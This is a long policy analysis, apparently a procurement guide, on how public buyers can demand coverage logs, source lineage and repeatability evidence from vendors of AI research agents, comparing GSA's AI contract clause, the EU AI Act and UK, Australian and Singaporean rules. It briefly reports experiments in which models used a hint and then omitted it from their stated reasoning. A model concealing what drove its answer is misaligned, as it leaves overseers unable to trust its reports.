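The draft also required contractors to supply documents about a system's decision-making, limitations and performance when the government asked. This covered only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", so a vendor that had never calculated a coverage figure would not have had to produce one.

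### What survived into the final clause

GSA's second draft, published on 17 June, applied only to large language models that process government data. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) explains that, because the subject is complex, the agency wanted comments before choosing between a quick policy change and formal rulemaking.

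The draft still included the duty to summarise intermediate steps. Commenters at the July session objected that it required only summaries, according to Alston Privacy. The June draft added trade secret protection to the documentation duties, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. It is a class deviation, which departs from the agency's acquisition regulation for a whole category of contracts without prior rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation after another round of public comment (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers can also choose to add it to existing contracts.

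The final text keeps the traceability requirement in a weaker form. The table compares the March draft with the final text, as *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) and Will describe it.

| Subject | March draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate steps | System must summarise them | Summary of the steps that the system performs and records |
| Sources | Complete attribution, with direct links and excerpts | Retrieval sources, where the system records them |
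| Missing capability | No exception | Best-effort development, with interim means |
| Access to the next model | Reasonable effort; 30 or 15 days | The same, with an exception when another company withdraws the model |
| Government's own tests | Contractor must provide the tools | Contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools |
| Suspension of use | Until the contractor resolves performance problems | At any time |

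The most important change is the phrase "to the extent the system performs and records those functions". The March version required a system that used retrieval to produce a summary with certain contents. Under paragraph (f) of the final clause, the contractor only has to summarise what its system already records. An integrator that logs every submission, with the length of the text the model received, therefore has to summarise much more than a competitor that logs only "search completed". The clause gives vendors no reason to record more.

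Zava's account of the final paragraph does not mention direct links or excerpts. An agency that needs them should require them in its own order rather than rely on the clause. An entry such as "Retrieval sources: submissions database" would arguably satisfy a duty to name sources, but it would not help anyone check the figure of 900.

The final text improves on the draft in some respects. The summary must be available through a documented API, a connection that lets the buyer's own software fetch the record. If the record lists the identifier of every submission the agent opened, the ministry can automatically match those submissions to its register and calculate part of its coverage table. The clause also states that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which agrees with the experiments in which models used a hint and then left it out of their stated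 reasoning.

If a required capability doesn't exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor may develop it on a best-effort basis and offer a temporary alternative. Zava suggests requesting one summary during the pilot and checking it for omissions. For the bridge consultation, the ministry could compare that summary with the submissions and check whether the summary mentions the filter and the length limit.

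### When the model changes

The clause is more useful for reproducibility, although the word doesn't appear in it. Before discontinuing or replacing a model, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old model and its successor. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

Fifteen days is enough time for the comparison the ministry needs. If one run over the submissions takes six hours, twenty runs of each of the two versions take 240 hours, or ten days, if the ministry can't run them in parallel. The staff would then have five days to read the results. They would need the frozen submissions and the instruction ready beforehand, since building a test from scratch could use up the whole period.

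Buyers who go through an integrator have less protection. When another company controls the model's retirement, the contractor must pass on the notice within five business days of receiving it and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November. An integrator that used all five business days would have told its customer on 7 October, leaving 54 days. OpenAI also planned to shut down its evaluation service on 30 November, so a buyer who relied on that service might have had to replace the model and the testing tool at the same time.

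The contractor must separately notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or degrades performance or truthfulness. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the problem, which may be months after the change. Until then, officials could unknowingly rely on reports from a weaker model.

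A change can also alter the answer without making the model worse by any general measure. If support for full closure fell from 18 of 20 runs to 6 of 20 while the new version scored higher on every public benchmark, the contractor could truthfully say that it had found no degradation. The ministry would discover the difference only by running its own comparison.

### Who owns and keeps the logs

The March draft gave the government ownership of the system's outputs. It defined outputs to include metadata and logs, but not technical data without government content or context, such as token counts and processing times. But the ministry would need the token counts to compare with the developer's bill and see whether the integrator's log is plausible.

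The final definition excludes "technical system-level generated information" and the contractor's background data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause also defines a new category, government usage context, for records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. If a log row shows that the software sent the model 6,000 of a submission's 31,000 characters, a contractor could call the row technical information, while an agency could argue that it records how the government handled a citizen's letter. Because the trace consists largely of such rows, the agency's order should list the fields it wants by name.

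The clause may also cause records to be lost. When the contract closes, the contractor must permanently delete government data and custom work unless the government directs otherwise in writing. The list Zava quotes includes "embeddings, indexes, and caches", along with copies, backups and derivatives. Deletion protects the people who wrote to the ministry, but it may also remove evidence needed later. If the ministry closes its contract in December and a haulage company challenges the decision in February, the record of the run may be gone, along with the search index that would show which letters the agent could have found. The ministry needs to export the trace before the contract closes or instruct the contractor in writing to keep it.

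The March draft set one retention period for logs, 90 days, and it applied only after a security incident. Losing 480 letters to a faulty scanner would not normally count as a security incident.

### The government's own tests

Paragraph (j) of the final clause gives the government the right to run automated tests on the system as deployed and configured for its users. This is better than testing a separate demonstration version, which might have a higher length limit. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content and "other factors determined by the Government". An agency could therefore add coverage and repeatability to those factors, load its sixty planted letters and run the agent twenty times.

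Under the March draft, the government's test data counted as government data and the government did not have to disclose them, so it could have kept its planted letters secret. The draft also required the contractor to provide the tools and interfaces, but the contractor now only has to make "best efforts" to provide them.

The right in paragraph (j) does not oblige the contractor to produce any figures. Agencies with a prepared test set and staff to judge the results can use the right to obtain most of the evidence they need about repeatability and recall, but agencies with neither will learn nothing from it.

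### Which uses the clause reaches

The final clause explicitly names agentic systems and also covers document and productivity tools in which a language model is a material feature. It is considerably broader than the June draft, which exempted AI embedded in common commercial products, as M-25-22 does. An agency that buys an office assistant through GSA can now claim the same summary of steps as one that buys a specialised research agent.

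In June the duties were to cover the whole supply chain, including developers and operators that had no contract with the government (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). The final version applies them to subcontractors only if they handle government data. That would normally include a developer whose servers receive the ministry's submissions, but not a company that publishes open weights that the integrator runs on its own machines. The prime contractor remains responsible for compliance and must make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors.

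The clause normally doesn't apply when a contractor uses AI only on its own internal systems. Deloitte's staff used AI this way to complete the citations for the Australian report, so a similar episode at a US agency could fall outside the clause even if the report misled the government. A contracting officer can extend the clause to such use, but has to think of it in advance. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some earlier commenters were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

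### The European Union

The EU's AI Act binds companies and public bodies whether or not a contract mentions it. Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, and certain uses in policing, migration, employment and education. An agent that reads a claimant's medical file and reports to the official who decides on a disability benefit might be high-risk, but one that summarises consultation responses about a bridge probably isn't.

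Nobody can enforce the high-risk duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. If a public body signs a two-year contract at the end of 2026, the duties will not apply for about the first half of it.

Article 10, on data governance, covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system. It requires these data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. It does not cover the data an agent reads in use. A provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, could therefore comply in full and still sell an agent that stops reading at 6,000 characters.

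Article 26 comes closer to addressing coverage, and it places the duty on the buyer. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system, must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A benefits office that loaded typed medical reports but left out handwritten ones would have trouble showing that it had done this. The Act defines input data broadly enough to include data a system acquires itself, such as web pages an agent selects. But the deployer's duty extends only to data under its control, so it may not cover those pages. Article 26 also does not set a coverage threshold or require a coverage percentage.

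Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works, but the Act lists what they must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. This list focuses on matches, so a face the system failed to recognise would leave less of a record.

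Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. West Midlands Police took about four months to trace its false sentence to Copilot, so six months would have been enough in that case. But the duty to keep logs of an agent's run on 9 June could end on 9 December, before a slow appeal reaches a court. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. That documentation describes where the training data came from, how the system works and how the provider tested it. An auditor in 2035 might learn from it how the product was supposed to process documents, but find no record of what it did with a particular claimant's file.

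Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and requires the system to maintain both consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. The consistency requirement does not set a level of agreement between repeated runs. A provider could report an average accuracy of 90% without disclosing whether the same 10% of cases always fail or different cases fail on each run. That difference would matter a great deal to a claimant whose result changes from one day to the next.

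Public buyers who don't want to wait until December 2027 can already use the EU's model contractual clauses for buying AI. Procurement experts wrote them with the European Commission's support, and the updated version dates from March 2025. One version follows the Act's high-risk requirements, and a lighter one is for systems the Act doesn't classify as high-risk. The clauses bind a supplier only if the buyer includes them in the contract.

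The ministry could therefore require automatic logs from its consultation agent under the model clauses, even though the Act probably wouldn't require them. The clauses also provide for help explaining an individual result, including the main factors behind it and what change to the input would have changed it. Checking the effect of a change to the input is close to the test for whether a source caused a statement. But the clauses don't define a frame or specify how many runs to compare, so the ministry would have to put its own measures in the annexes.

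### The United Kingdom

Britain relies mainly on guidance. The government's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement*, which are not binding, advise departments to assess their data before starting a purchase, to avoid "black box" algorithms and dependence on one vendor, and to plan for the system's whole life. A department that assessed its data carefully would count its letters, notice that many are handwritten, and have the beginnings of a frame before any vendor bid. But the guidelines do not tell departments to ask what share of those letters the product read.

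Crown Commercial Service, the government's central purchasing body, sets up agreements through which public bodies can buy from approved suppliers, and publishes guidance on using them. The buyer still describes its own need and runs the competition, so it can add a requirement such as "report coverage separately for letters and online forms". Being an approved supplier does not show that a company can meet such a requirement.

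Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government departments and other public bodies that deliver services to the public must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with people. This requirement comes from government policy rather than an act of Parliament. It applies to the public body, which has to get the details from its supplier.

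A full record describes the tool's purpose, role in the decision, models, data, performance and risks. The record for Consult shows how candid a record under the standard can be, since it even gives the number of errors that policy advisers made in an early test. A buyer would struggle to get such figures from most vendors.

But a record describes a tool, not the data covered in each run. If a department used Consult on twelve consultations and a scanner lost 480 letters in one of them, every line of the record could still be accurate. The standard also wouldn't have caught the football match that never took place, because its mandatory scope doesn't include local police forces and a register of official tools would not have listed an intelligence manager's unauthorised use of Copilot.

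### Australia and Singapore

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for AI, which reached version 2.0 in 2025. Like the EU's clauses, they bind a supplier only when a buyer adopts them. They cover purchases of AI systems and purchases of other services in which the seller uses AI, such as a consulting report. In the second case, the seller must get the buyer's approval to use AI and keep records of how it is used.

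These terms address the problem GSA's clause mostly leaves out. Under them, Deloitte would have needed permission for the tools that completed its citations, as well as for the code analysis the department had approved. The department would then have had a reason to ask how staff checked the footnotes. But the record-keeping obligation does not by itself require a lineage record for each footnote, so a seller could properly document its use of ChatGPT and still cite a book that doesn't exist.

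Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and is meant for any organisation that deploys agents, not only public buyers. It recommends limiting what an agent can do and access, keeping named people accountable, adding technical controls and telling users what they are responsible for.

The framework deals specifically with agents, so its testing advice fits them better than most of the older rules do. It recommends checking whether an agent completes the whole task, follows policy and uses its tools correctly, instead of judging only the final text. It also recommends repeating tests and varying the conditions, since an agent may behave differently each time. A vendor that followed this advice would have much of the data for a repeatability figure. However, the framework does not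 require the vendor to calculate that figure or show it to the buyer, and it does not specify whether 18 matching recommendations out of 20 are enough to close a bridge.

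## The case for requiring this evidence, and the objections

No public rule yet requires a vendor to state how much its agent read, so a ministry that wants the figure has to demand it and defend the demand to vendors and to its own finance department. The argument for demanding it has five premises and needs all of them, because requiring a record that nobody can produce, or that nobody opens, costs money without helping anyone catch errors.

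| Premise | How well it holds |
|---|---|
| 1. Officials cannot judge an agent's report by reading it | Holds for omissions; weaker for false statements on subjects the official knows |
| 2. Coverage, lineage and reproducibility records reveal errors that reading misses | Holds for particular kinds of error; few experiments |
| 3. Vendors can supply the records at acceptable cost | Holds for records an integrator makes itself; full testing is worth its cost only for high-stakes uses |
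| 4. Buyers will use them | Lacks evidence, and the nearest studies are discouraging |
| 5. The contract is the right place to demand them | Holds for records of a particular run; weak for anything only the model developer controls |

### What reading can and cannot catch

The first premise is almost certainly true of omissions, such as the 480 letters that the software failed to parse. False statements are different, because a knowledgeable reader may recognise them, as Rudge did with the Deloitte report. But officials usually buy agents to report on material they haven't read. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small study of people in that position, in which 16 participants each answered three questions with help from ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and in 9 of those the participant submitted the same wrong answer.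 Their average confidence in these wrong answers was 6.15 on a seven-point scale, slightly higher than when they agreed with a correct one (5.97). Several said they judged an answer by how well ChatGPT explained it. The researchers wanted to learn what influences people and warn against reading the numbers as rates. The model dates from 2024, and current models make fewer such mistakes but write at least as persuasively.

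A sceptic could reply that officials can't judge a junior analyst's report by reading it either, and nobody demands a log of every letter she opened. But an official can ask the analyst what she read. She will probably remember leaving out a folder, and she has a reputation to lose if she lies. The sceptic is right about consistency, though. If a ministry demands evidence of coverage from an agent's vendor, it should demand the same from a consulting firm that bids for the same task. It would have been fair to ask Deloitte's consultants for a list of the works they consulted even if they had never used ChatGPT.

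### Whether people with records catch more errors

Some errors, such as a submission cut off at 6,000 characters, are obvious from the record alone. It is harder to determine whether people notice false statements when they have the sources in front of them.

In the ChatGPT study, each participant went through the questions twice, the second time with suggested follow-up prompts. Over both rounds, participants gave the right answer in 11 cases where ChatGPT's was wrong, and in 7 of them the participant had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, and a participant who had first accepted its answer found the mistake by checking a source. But of the 30 cases in which participants checked sources, 4 still ended with ChatGPT's wrong answer.

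The form of the evidence also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, asked people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some answers with plausible false ones, so that about 30% were wrong. One group received the whole article, a second received the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third received a language model's explanation of why the answer was right.

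People with the three paragraphs judged the answers about as accurately as people with the whole article, and faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more of the false answers. This was partly because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, true or false. Vendors' products may produce more balanced explanations, but an integrator that offers "the agent's reasons" instead of the passages the agent used is offering the kind of evidence that did worst in this test.

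All three groups had some evidence, so the experiment compares kinds of evidence and doesn't measure how much having evidence helps. Irons and colleagues also found signs that the whole article works better for complicated answers, and cite earlier work in which people who saw only extracts missed more key information. A linked excerpt would help an official at the ministry reject a false sentence but not find an omission.

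Repeat runs can expose errors, but they can also mislead. When ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006, one participant noticed, asked further questions and reached the right answer. However, participants also gave repetition as a reason for trusting an answer. In the second round, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, while they changed only 3 answers. Twenty matching recommendations could reassure an official in the same way, so the agreement figure should always be reported with the coverage figures.

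No published experiment seems to have tested the ministry's situation by giving some officials only an agent's long report, giving others the report with its coverage log and sources, and counting the planted errors each group finds. A government department could run one with forty officials and an old consultation. Until somebody does, the second premise depends on the arithmetic of the logs and on small studies of short factual questions.

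### What developers disclose without being forced

Buyers wouldn't have to demand this kind of evidence if vendors already published it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They used public sources up to the end of 2025 and gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

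The researchers found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries on safety and evaluation. The share missing was higher for agents that automate business work (66%) than for chat products (44%). They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents. Security certificates and SOC 2 reports were much more common. HubSpot, for instance, holds such certificates for its Breeze agents and reports that an outside firm tried to break into them, but it doesn't publish the method or the results.

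Traces are the most relevant item for a buyer. Ten of the 30 agents gave users a detailed record of their actions and visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. For many of the business products, the researchers couldn't tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A vendor may show a paying customer more than it publishes, and the Index leaves out specialised products like the ministry's. Even so, it is hard to claim that detailed traces can't be supplied when ten products already supply them.

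Model developers have become less open by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. The average score was about 40, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the index added new questions and companies. But OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, and several companies had stopped disclosing information they used to disclose. Companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

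The scores ranged from 14 to 95. IBM scored highest, followed by Writer and AI21 Labs, and all three sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask harder questions before they sign, although Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also class as focused on businesses, scored near the middle. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also scored higher, so the scores partly measure effort. Still, IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions and stay in business.

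### The contractors' case

The best argument against the third premise comes from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). The Coalition, an association of companies that sell to the US government, was responding in August to the June draft of GSA's clause.

It argues that most contractors build on or use another company's language model, and the developer keeps the model's internal processing and training data to itself. A contractor therefore can't "compel the level of intermediate-step disclosure" that the draft required. It can't bargain for disclosure either, because the large developers sell on standard terms. They don't accept extra duties that come from one customer's government contract or sign a statement of compliance for each contract. A contractor may not learn that a model has changed until the developer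 publishes release notes. If GSA's clause overrides a contractor's commercial terms, the contractor becomes liable for the developer's refusal without gaining any power over the developer.

Palantir, which sells data platforms to governments, made a similar complaint, calling it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

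The argument is sound for the developer's part of the system, but most of the evidence the ministry wants comes from the integrator's part. The integrator's software failed to parse the letters, ran the filter and cut off submissions at 6,000 characters, all before the model received any text. The Coalition partly concedes this, writing that "the Contractor can document its own implementation", including how it configured its prompts, how it validated its retrieval system, and what samples of the output looked like.

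| Evidence | Who can produce it | Does it need the developer's help? |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage counts for each stage | Integrator | No |
| Text sent to the model, and the model's response | Integrator | No |
| Links from each label to a submission | Integrator | No |
| Results of twenty runs | Integrator or ministry | No, while the model is available |
| Exact model version | Integrator | Partly; the developer has to offer dated versions |
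| Advance notice of a model change | Developer | Yes |
| The model's unsummarised reasoning | Developer | Yes |
| Training data | Developer | Yes |

With the first four rows, the ministry could answer most of its questions about the bridge report. The Coalition's objection is much stronger when an integrator resells a developer's complete research agent. The agent then searches and reads on the developer's servers, and the integrator may receive only a finished report with links. A buyer who needs coverage figures would do better to choose another product than to sign a clause that the integrator can't fulfil.

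Some of the Coalition's proposed remedies would go too far for a buyer. It wants the clause to apply only when government data goes directly into the model, and to disregard what other software does before and after. That may be a reasonable test of whether the clause belongs in a contract, but if the ministry limited its records in the same way, they would leave out the 480 letters, which never reached the model. The Coalition also proposes that contractors rely on developers' SOC 2 reports and security certificates, but these usually don't cover how much an agent read.

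In *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, its response to the March draft, the Coalition for Government Procurement had gone further. It asked GSA to exempt contractors from summarising intermediate steps and from explaining why the system chose a particular model, because language models can't reliably document their own reasoning. That is a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself, but it doesn't prevent logging, because ordinary software can record which model it called and what text it sent without explaining why.

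### Secrets and personal data

Many of the Coalition's trade-secret worries are about ownership. It feared that the June draft would give the government ownership of prompts, workflow templates and retrieval designs that a contractor had developed for many customers. A ministry can avoid most of that dispute by asking for the right to inspect and copy the records of its own runs, and letting the vendor keep ownership of the methods.

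The ministry and the integrator still have conflicting interests over the filter. The ministry may want to know why the filter rejected 3,000 submissions, while the integrator may regard the filter's rules as its main asset. Publishing the rules would also show campaigners how to write text that passes. In this case, the ministry does not need the rules if it is allowed to read the rejected submissions.

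The June draft pointed to a partial solution to the privacy risk of detailed logs. It called for audit logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log could hold an identifier, two text lengths and a hash for every submission, which is enough to calculate coverage. Lineage also needs the text, which the ministry can keep in its own storage, where it already holds the letters. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objects that a contractor can't immediately erase data from a cloud company's automatic backups, and this arrangement reduces that problem too.

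### What the records cost

Vendors complain about the volume of logs. The Coalition for Government Procurement accepted logging as reasonable in principle but warned of "massive audit trails" and called saving every interim response impractical. For a task like the ministry's, storage is a minor expense. If the agent exchanges 9 million tokens with the model, at about four characters each, the text takes up 36 megabytes. A thousand such runs would need 36 gigabytes, or 72 cents a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. Page images and repeated copies could multiply that a hundredfold, to $72 a month.

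Repeat runs cost more, at $45 each or $900 for twenty, assuming a price of $5 per million tokens. Labor is the largest expense, at about three working days in total. The elusion test takes ten hours. Two readers who each spend five minutes on each of 50 cited sentences need a little over eight hours between them, and comparing 120 log entries with the original submissions takes another six hours at three minutes per entry.

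The full set of tests makes sense only where a wrong report could do serious harm or where the buyer will use the same agent many times. Three days of testing is a short time before closing a bridge that carries 10,000 crossings a day, but far too long for an agent that drafts the staff newsletter. A basic log takes so little work that buyers can require it more widely.

The Coalition reasonably objects that it would be unworkable to make every employee of a contractor log each use of a general AI tool. A record that a consultant asked a chatbot to shorten an email would help no one. Deloitte's use of ChatGPT for citations mattered because the result went into the report, so a contract could require records only for AI output that ends up in the delivered work.

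Small vendors have the strongest complaint about cost. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, warned GSA that compliance could burden small businesses disproportionately, and asked for a phased timetable. If a log and an export function cost $50,000 to build, they add 1% to the price of a $5 million contract and 50% to the price of a $100,000 one. If small firms stop bidding, competition falls and prices rise, as the Coalition predicted in its comments on the March draft. Neither association estimated how many firms would stop bidding. After GSA published the final clause, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, another industry group, still saw areas that "could hamper technology companies" from selling to government, as Will reports.

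A shared log format would reduce the burden, since a small firm could build the logging once for all its customers. Small integrators that wrote their own retrieval software may find logging easier than large resellers do. The legal work of collecting statements from suppliers is probably harder for them.

### Whether anyone will look

The fourth premise is the weakest. In the user tests in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people seldom examined chatbots' references. ChatGPT's users did so most often, but they hovered over references only about 22% of the time and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4.0, even for systems with less accurate references.

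An official who opened citations at that rate would open 6 of the 50 in a report. If nine of the 50 were unsupported, she would have a 28% chance of opening none of those nine. Officials with a decision to defend may be more careful than volunteers in a test, but they are also short of time.

Records that nobody reads can do harm by making a report seem more credible. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research which found that people became more confident in their answers when an AI response came with sources, which seemed to make the response more credible. A 400-page log attached to a report could have the same effect on an official who never opens it. The review also cites evidence that people engage more with sources shown within the response, for example behind a dropdown button, so a record's design can make some difference to whether officials read it.

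A disclosure requirement can take a long time to put into practice, as rules on governments' own use of AI show. Britain announced in February 2024 that its algorithmic transparency standard would become compulsory for central departments. The Open Government Partnership counted only 59 records when it wrote about the scheme, and reported that a mandate alone doesn't produce immediate action. Staff had to search through large amounts of data to find the tools, with help from a central team working with departments' chief data officers. The register later grew to 125 records. According to the OECD, departments met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025, but the target excluded their associated public bodies.

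Australia made AI transparency statements mandatory for government agencies in February 2025. A year later, researchers found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or contained little information (ADM+S Centre, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026).

Both examples concern documents that officials write, and nobody seems to have measured how often procurement staff open the documents that vendors send them. The Australian employment department did check Deloitte's footnotes, but it looked for broken links. GSA's final clause allows similarly limited checks. Contractors can use flowdowns (clauses they pass on to subcontractors), statements from those subcontractors and documented due diligence to demonstrate compliance, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contracting officer could file all three without seeing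 any log entries.

But the premise doesn't have to be true of every official. If 5% of the rows marked "read in full" are wrong, one person who checks 60 random rows has a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and the work takes a morning. The record can also be useful later to people such as a court, an auditor or a police watchdog. And a vendor that expects a random check has a reason to get its log right. So the case for requiring records largely depends on buyers assigning somebody to sample them, rather than expecting ordinary readers to do the checking.

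### Contracts and the alternatives

A contract is useful here because it can name the exact material, such as 12,000 submissions in a particular register, and set a financial consequence for failure, as the Australian department did with Deloitte's last instalment. It can also limit a vendor's risk. The Coalition objected that the June draft left blank the maximum a contractor would owe towards the cost of decommissioning a model after a termination for cause. GSA then set the limit at 25% of the affected order, Will reports.

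The disadvantage is that the terms a buyer can get depend on its bargaining power, and a town council that buys forty office licences has almost none. Even GSA's traceability requirement shrank between March and September. Zava advises private companies to copy the structure of GSA's clause at their next renewal but not to assume that they have GSA's leverage.

Regulation could apply to developers that refuse to negotiate. It could also protect people who aren't parties to the contract. A claimant who loses a benefit because an agent skipped half of her medical file, for example, can't enforce the ministry's agreement with its vendor. Staufer and colleagues take the gaps in their Index as a sign that voluntary reporting isn't enough and that structured requirements may be needed. But legislation is slow, as the postponement of the EU's high-risk duties shows, and legislators writing one law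 for every sector can't specify which letters belong in the count for a particular consultation.

Central testing would spare each buyer from repeating the same work. The Coalition itself suggests that GSA negotiate terms with the main model developers and publish a list of accepted companies. That would address problems integrators can't solve, such as getting notice of model changes and access to dated versions. A government laboratory could also measure how consistent each common model is and how well it reads handwriting. The US government has begun to examine models centrally, but for security risks. According to Will, White House officials said in August that it would review closed models and leave open ones alone. A central laboratory could not, however, find faults in a particular integrator's system, such as a filter that rejects letters from one town.

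A ministry that runs its own tests gets results for its own material and doesn't have to take the vendor's word. But a new test can't reconstruct what the agent did on 9 June, and the ministry needs the vendor's permission and technical access to test at all. For now, it has to secure both the records of past runs and the right to test through the contract.

The fifth premise therefore holds for evidence that only the integrator has. For evidence that only the developer has, central negotiation or regulation is more promising, because no single buyer can make the developer provide it. Small buyers could get some of the benefit of both if a central purchasing body, such as Britain's Crown Commercial Service, included a basic logging duty in its agreements with approved suppliers. The town council with forty licences would then receive the log without bargaining for it.

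## What to ask for at each stage of a purchase

Several public bodies have published forms and clauses that the transport ministry could copy. Those of the GovAI Coalition (2025) are among the most widely used. The City of San José founded this network in 2023, and two years later it had over 850 American public agencies as members. The coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a questionnaire for vendors about a system's training data, test data, performance, updates and weaknesses. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (GovAI Coalition, 2024) describes a companion document, the Vendor Agreement, which an agency attaches to its contract. The agreement has ten provisions, on subjects such as performance, human oversight and auditing, and requires the vendor to keep its FactSheet up to date.

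The FactSheet has no questions about how much of the buyer's material the system reads, how to trace an answer to its sources, or whether a second run matches the first. A vendor could mention handwriting under "poor conditions" but wouldn't have to give a number.

Many vendors leave numbers out of their FactSheets even where the form asks for them. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Twenty-one contained no performance results, and 18 of those named a measure without giving a figure. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. In interviews, vendors worried that competitors could get their answers through public records requests, and integrators often lacked information about the models they built on. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation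 and relying on pilots, tests and independent audits for the evaluation.

A buyer will learn more by asking for a number, the total it is out of and the file it came from. It is much easier for a vendor to answer vaguely when asked "How accurate is your system?" than when asked "Of the last 1,000 handwritten pages your customers loaded, how many did your system convert to text?"

### Three tiers

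The full list of evidence would be excessive for most purchases. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Procurement Guide* (2026), written for American justice agencies, sets core contract terms for every system and adds others for systems that pose a substantial risk. It requires independent validation and audit rights for outside experts only for the higher-risk systems. A middle level is useful for agents that read and report, because a consultation report can lead to an important decision without deciding any one person's case. The three tiers below are inferred from the guide's scheme and the cost of each test.

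| | Background reading | Advice to a decision-maker | Individual rights or large sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A digest of news about bridge repairs | The bridge consultation report | A disability benefit claim |
| Frame | One sentence naming the folder or websites | A register of every item | A list of every document in each person's file |
| Coverage | Number of items opened; list of failures | Counts for each stage and channel | The same for each file; people read whatever the agent could not |
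| Lineage | Working links | Stored sources; staff check a sample | An official opens the source of every finding that affects the result |
| Repeatability | None | Twenty runs of the main question | Repeat runs on a sample of cases, including close ones |
| Outside check | Existing security report | The buyer's own samples | Independent expert; a person re-performs some cases |

If the agent is used for background reading, such as a news digest, the buyer can drop the samples, frozen copies and repeat runs, because they would cost more than a mistake would. The buyer should still ask for the list of failures, because software can produce it automatically.

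A ministry that needs advice doesn't need an outside expert if it has the material and staff who can read it. It can also check a sample of citations instead of all of them, since one unsupported sentence about noise probably won't change the decision on the bridge.

An average coverage rate is not enough for decisions about individuals. Suppose each claimant's file has 20 documents and the software fails to parse 2% of documents at random. The agency could report 98% coverage, yet about a third of claimants would have at least one document missing. So in this tier, a person must read every document the agent can't.

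Material can also move up a tier without anyone deciding it should. The Copilot search at West Midlands Police began as background research and ended up in a report to the advisory group. A digest should therefore carry a line such as "not checked for use in decisions". Anyone who wants to rely on it should run the task again with the evidence the higher tier requires.

Buyers of office licences usually can't negotiate any of this. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* suggests that they compare the vendor's standard terms with their own requirements. A town council could do this with the table above. If the council's product gives links but no list of failures, staff can use it for background reading as long as they know it may have skipped something. They should not use it to summarise objections to a planning application.

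### The specification

In this and the following tables, the last column names a published template that contains the item or something close to it. Items marked "Inferred" come from none of these templates but follow from the failures and tests in earlier sections.

| Item and form | Who produces it | How the buyer checks it | What a gap means | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame: a register with each item's identifier, date, channel, file type and length | Buyer | Compares it with a separate count, such as the post room's | Nobody can calculate coverage | Inferred |
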